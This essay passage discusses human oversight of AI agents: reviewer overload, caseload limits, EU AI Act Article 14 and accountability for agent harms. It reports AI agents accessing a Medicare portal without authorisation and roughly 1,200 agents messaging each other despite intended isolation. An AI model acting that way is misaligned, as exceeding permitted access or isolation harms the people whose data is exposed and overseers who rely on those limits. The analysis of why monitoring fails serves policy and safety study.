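Nobody can undo the disclosure of private information, so it matters how soon someone discovers it. In June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. At least a month therefore passed before the company knew, and at least two months before it told the government.

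A reviewer who discovers in August that unauthorised access occurred in June is too late to prevent it, though the discovery can help prevent the next case. A company that counted this as a caught error would overstate how much its reviewers protect people. The dates don't show whether a log contained a warning that nobody read or no warning at all.

Even a complete log may be too long to read. In a July 2026 OpenAI test that METR investigated, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Reading the messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. Ten seconds is a guess, and it leaves no time to investigate anything odd.

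A company could divide the messages among 24 people and finish in a day, but each would read only about 2,900 of them. One person might read a harmless-looking request while another read the messages of the agent that acted on it. Reid and colleagues also point out that when planning is spread across many agents, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning, so a reviewer has to reconstruct it.

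Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents are too fast and too numerous for the people overseeing them to follow. It leads to automation bias, approval fatigue and eventually a loss of skill. They warn that saturation can exist long before it results in a serious failure. An organisation with no recorded incidents may already be saturated, as Uber's test programme arguably was before the crash.

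Their main remedy is a risk-based limit on how much each reviewer handles. Suppose an engineer can carefully review 60 changes a day, and her agents produce 90. Without a limit, she has to give each change two-thirds of the time it needs or approve 30 without review. With a limit, the company must add another reviewer or make some agents wait. Turan's model addresses which requests to send to a reviewer who is getting tired, whereas this limit also slows the agents down.

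Reid and colleagues suggest finding the right limit by comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what careful reviewers find in the same cases when they have plenty of time. They also recommend recording how long requests wait and how long people spend on each. They offer this as guidance and don't report a trial of it. A limit slows work down, and speed is often why the company bought agents. It also won't protect much if managers can lift it whenever a deadline approaches.

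### What Article 14 requires

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but sets no such limit. The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if people use it in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Under Article 14, providers, meaning the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current as of July 2026, says that the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

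- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

All of these describe what a person must be enabled to do, but none specifies what share of errors she should catch, how many decisions she may face in an hour, or how long she should have for each.

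Requiring awareness of automation bias is an odd remedy, since students who knew that their aid made mistakes still followed many of its false instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual contains a warning, but can hardly check whether a reviewer remembered it at the end of a long shift. The reviewer's caseload would be easier to inspect and probably matters more.

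*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act requires too little of deployers, the organisations that use a system. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must monitor the system and assign competent people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. But on the paper's reading, the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry out the measures the provider specified. If a provider recommended two reviewers per shift, the deployer might be free to employ only one. Uber likewise had cameras for checking on its operators but seldom used them.

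Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14 suits agents. A stop button is useful only if someone can follow what the agent is doing and halt it in a safe state. Recalculating June's invoices would take seconds, and stopping it halfway would leave some customers with new invoices and others with old ones. The agent may also have done something that can't be undone.

Article 14 does prescribe a procedure for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, requiring at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second person to share the monitoring didn't reduce errors. Separate verification should work better if neither person knows the other's answer, but it doubles the work, and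 the same blurred picture may mislead both people.

Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so it will be some time before anyone can measure what these rules achieve. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many won't be high-risk. An agent that fixes a subscription billing program probably wouldn't be, so its supervisor wouldn't benefit from Article 14.

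### How oversight rules can do harm

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that an oversight rule may do more harm than good if reviewers can't fulfil it. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that people can do what these policies ask. Such a requirement legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and point to the official who is supposed to correct it. This gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for both the agency and the vendor to avoid responsibility.

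Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could go ahead. For an approval step like the one Anthropic tested, the agency would have to disclose how few of the dangerous commands people had refused, which would make it hard to describe that step as its main safeguard.

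Green's argument applies less directly to Article 14 than to a law that relies on oversight alone. The Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain. Green was writing about government algorithms, many of which advise an official on one decision at a time, and people do improve some of these decisions. But an agent's supervisor often has less time per decision and less information than an official with a case file, so the evidence Green asks for seems more necessary with agents.

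In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the supervisor of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, the blame falls on the nearest person, even if she had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, mishandled it. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, and Elish argues that this drew attention away from the automation that had left them unprepared.

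The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her argument. Uber, which had removed the operator's colleague, disabled the emergency braking and left the footage unwatched, faced no criminal charge after prosecutors concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for one. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

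But she had a clear view of the road and enough time to brake, and she chose to stream a show. Elish's description fits someone who approves "python3 setup.py" much better, because that person could have paid full attention and still not known what the script would do. Zhong and colleagues list such approvals among the causes that involve the user, under the sympathetic heading "The Overwhelmed Reviewer", although the companies that built the agents designed the requests.

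### Keeping someone responsible

Someone still has to answer for what an agent does, even if these objections seem to favour removing the human supervisor. Reid and colleagues note that an AI can't be held answerable or punished, so an agent with a good record is still not accountable in the way an employee is. If a company could blame a mistake on the agent alone, the person harmed would have nobody to claim against and the company would have less reason to prevent the next mistake.

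Courts have so far shown little sympathy for that defence. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that published incidents have made harm from agents foreseeable, so a director can't escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Directors therefore shouldn't authorise an agent without limiting its authority and keeping the power to revoke it.

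A California lawsuit may test how much monitoring the law expects of developers. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The case has only begun. The allegations concern what the company provided rather than whether one employee missed a message.

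Blycha and colleagues want every agent to be registered to an identified legal person, which could be a company, so that an injured party knows whom to pursue. They acknowledge that their system still needs testing in practice. Registration would establish who is responsible for an agent's actions, but it wouldn't help anyone notice a bad action sooner.

The person accountable for an agent doesn't have to be the one who checks each of its actions. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner, instead of looking for a culprit afterwards. For the billing agent, the owner might be the manager who decides how many agents each engineer runs, which databases the agents can reach, and whether anyone tests the reviewers. That manager can reduce the risk in ways that aren't open to an engineer reviewing her sixtieth request.

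Naming a responsible person isn't enough if that person lacks the knowledge for the job. When the car hit the pedestrian, Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager. It had given those duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management and already had a test programme to run.
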